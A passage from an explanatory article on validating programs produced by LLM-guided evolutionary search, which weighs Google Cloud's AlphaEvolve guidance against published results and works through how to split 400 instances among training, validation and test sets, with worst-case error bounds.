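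Measuring the winning programs on the real system exposes the simulator's errors in scoring them. Those measurements can also improve the simulator, but they then become its training data, so the improved version has to be checked against new measurements. If another evaluator found by search is added to check the first, it needs checking too. The process eventually needs a standard that the search can't change, such as a mathematical proof, a physical measurement or a person's judgement.

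### Google's guidance and the evidence

Google Cloud's published guidance for AlphaEvolve users offers advice rather than experimental results, but the evidence supports most of it. It recommends confirming winners with a more resource-intensive measurement than the one that guided the search, and the evaluation cascades for agentic scaffolds support this. It also recommends checking correctness before speed. This check is necessary but covers only the cases it runs. The kernel evaluator checked correctness first, and 16 winners still failed on the held-out configuration.

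The advice to use fixed scenarios and random seeds is meant to reduce noise in the scores. In a case described by Cheng and colleagues, the network simulator varied the starting times of data flows by up to 10 milliseconds, so the same program got different scores. GEPA, which first requires a new program to improve on a small sample, rejected 89 to 97% of its proposals. With GPT-5, GEPA averaged 68.97 over three runs, the same as the published method it was meant to improve on. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median of several evaluations, which takes more computation than fixing the seed.

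Fixed scenarios are easier to overfit. The kernel searches overfitted to three fixed configurations, although AIRA2 gained from a fixed data split. A sensible compromise is to compare candidates on the same scenarios during the search and use different ones to choose the final program.

Google Cloud also suggests putting error logs into later prompts. Cheng and colleagues partly tested how much detail to include, using the cloud-scheduling problem. Programs cut costs by 7.7% when the search received only the overall cost, 13.0% when it received the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% when it received a full breakdown for every scenario. The researchers attribute the weaker result for full detail to overfitting. That fits the theory, because detailed feedback reveals more about the instances, but a long breakdown may also distract the language model. Comparing training and test scores at each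 level of detail would help separate the two explanations.

Google Cloud advises against using a language model as a judge for the live score, while Vesper uses one to veto candidates. A veto gives the search less to optimise than a graded score does. Ishibashi and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the veto, so their results give no reason to reject Google's advice.

The guidance is weakest on data splits, since it doesn't clearly ask for a separate set of instances to re-validate the winners.

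### Dividing 400 instances

Suppose a team has 400 instances, each scored from 0 to 1, and can evaluate up to 1,000 candidates. It uses 200 instances for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The bound for fixed programs gives the worst-case error of each score at 95% confidence.

If the team validates all 1,000 candidates, every validation score is within 0.23 of the true value. If it validates only a shortlist of ten chosen by training score, the maximum error falls to 0.17. The test score of the program it returns is within 0.14 of the true value. The validation limits hold if no candidate depends on validation data, and the test limit holds if the team uses the test set only once.

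These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. A score on 100 pass-or-fail instances has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If all the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the best validation score would be too high on average by at most about 0.16 with 1,000 candidates and 0.08 with ten.

A shortlist makes validation more reliable, but it can leave out the best program. If the search has overfitted, the ten programs with the highest training scores may all be versions of the same overfitted program. Choosing the shortlist from separate islands or lineages reduces this risk without requiring more instances.

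The table shows what happens when the team moves instances between the sets.

| Training / validation / test | Error, 1,000 validated | Error, 10 validated | Error, test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 100 / 100 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 100 / 200 / 100 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 100 / 100 / 200 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 300 / 50 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 200 / 200 / 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 | – |

More validation instances make it easier to choose the best program on the shortlist. More test instances make the final report more accurate but don't improve the program. More training instances can help the search find better programs, but they barely improve the guarantee on training scores. After 1,000 rounds of yes-or-no feedback, Gallego's bound is about 1.3 with 200 training instances and 1.1 with 300, and neither is useful because the score can't exceed 1.

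The best balance between training and validation data depends on where the search is failing. If the shortlisted programs all do badly in validation, the team probably needs more training data or a better source of candidates. If several do well and their scores are close, more validation data will help the team choose between them.

The last row of the table implies that, with a shortlist of ten, merging the validation and test sets gives a worst-case error of 0.12 for the winner, compared with 0.14 for a separate test set. In this example, merging gives the tighter bound for any shortlist of fewer than 40 programs. But the merged score is biased upwards, and its guarantee fails if anyone revises a program after seeing that score. A separate test set gives an unbiased score and remains valid after a revision, provided nobody has looked at the test set.

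None of these figures covers a change in conditions. The team could replace 20 of the 100 test instances with ones from unusual conditions and report their scores separately. With 80 ordinary instances instead of 100, the error would rise only from 0.14 to 0.15. If the other 20 are random draws from the unusual conditions, their average score has a worst-case error of 0.30, so they can reliably reveal only a large failure.
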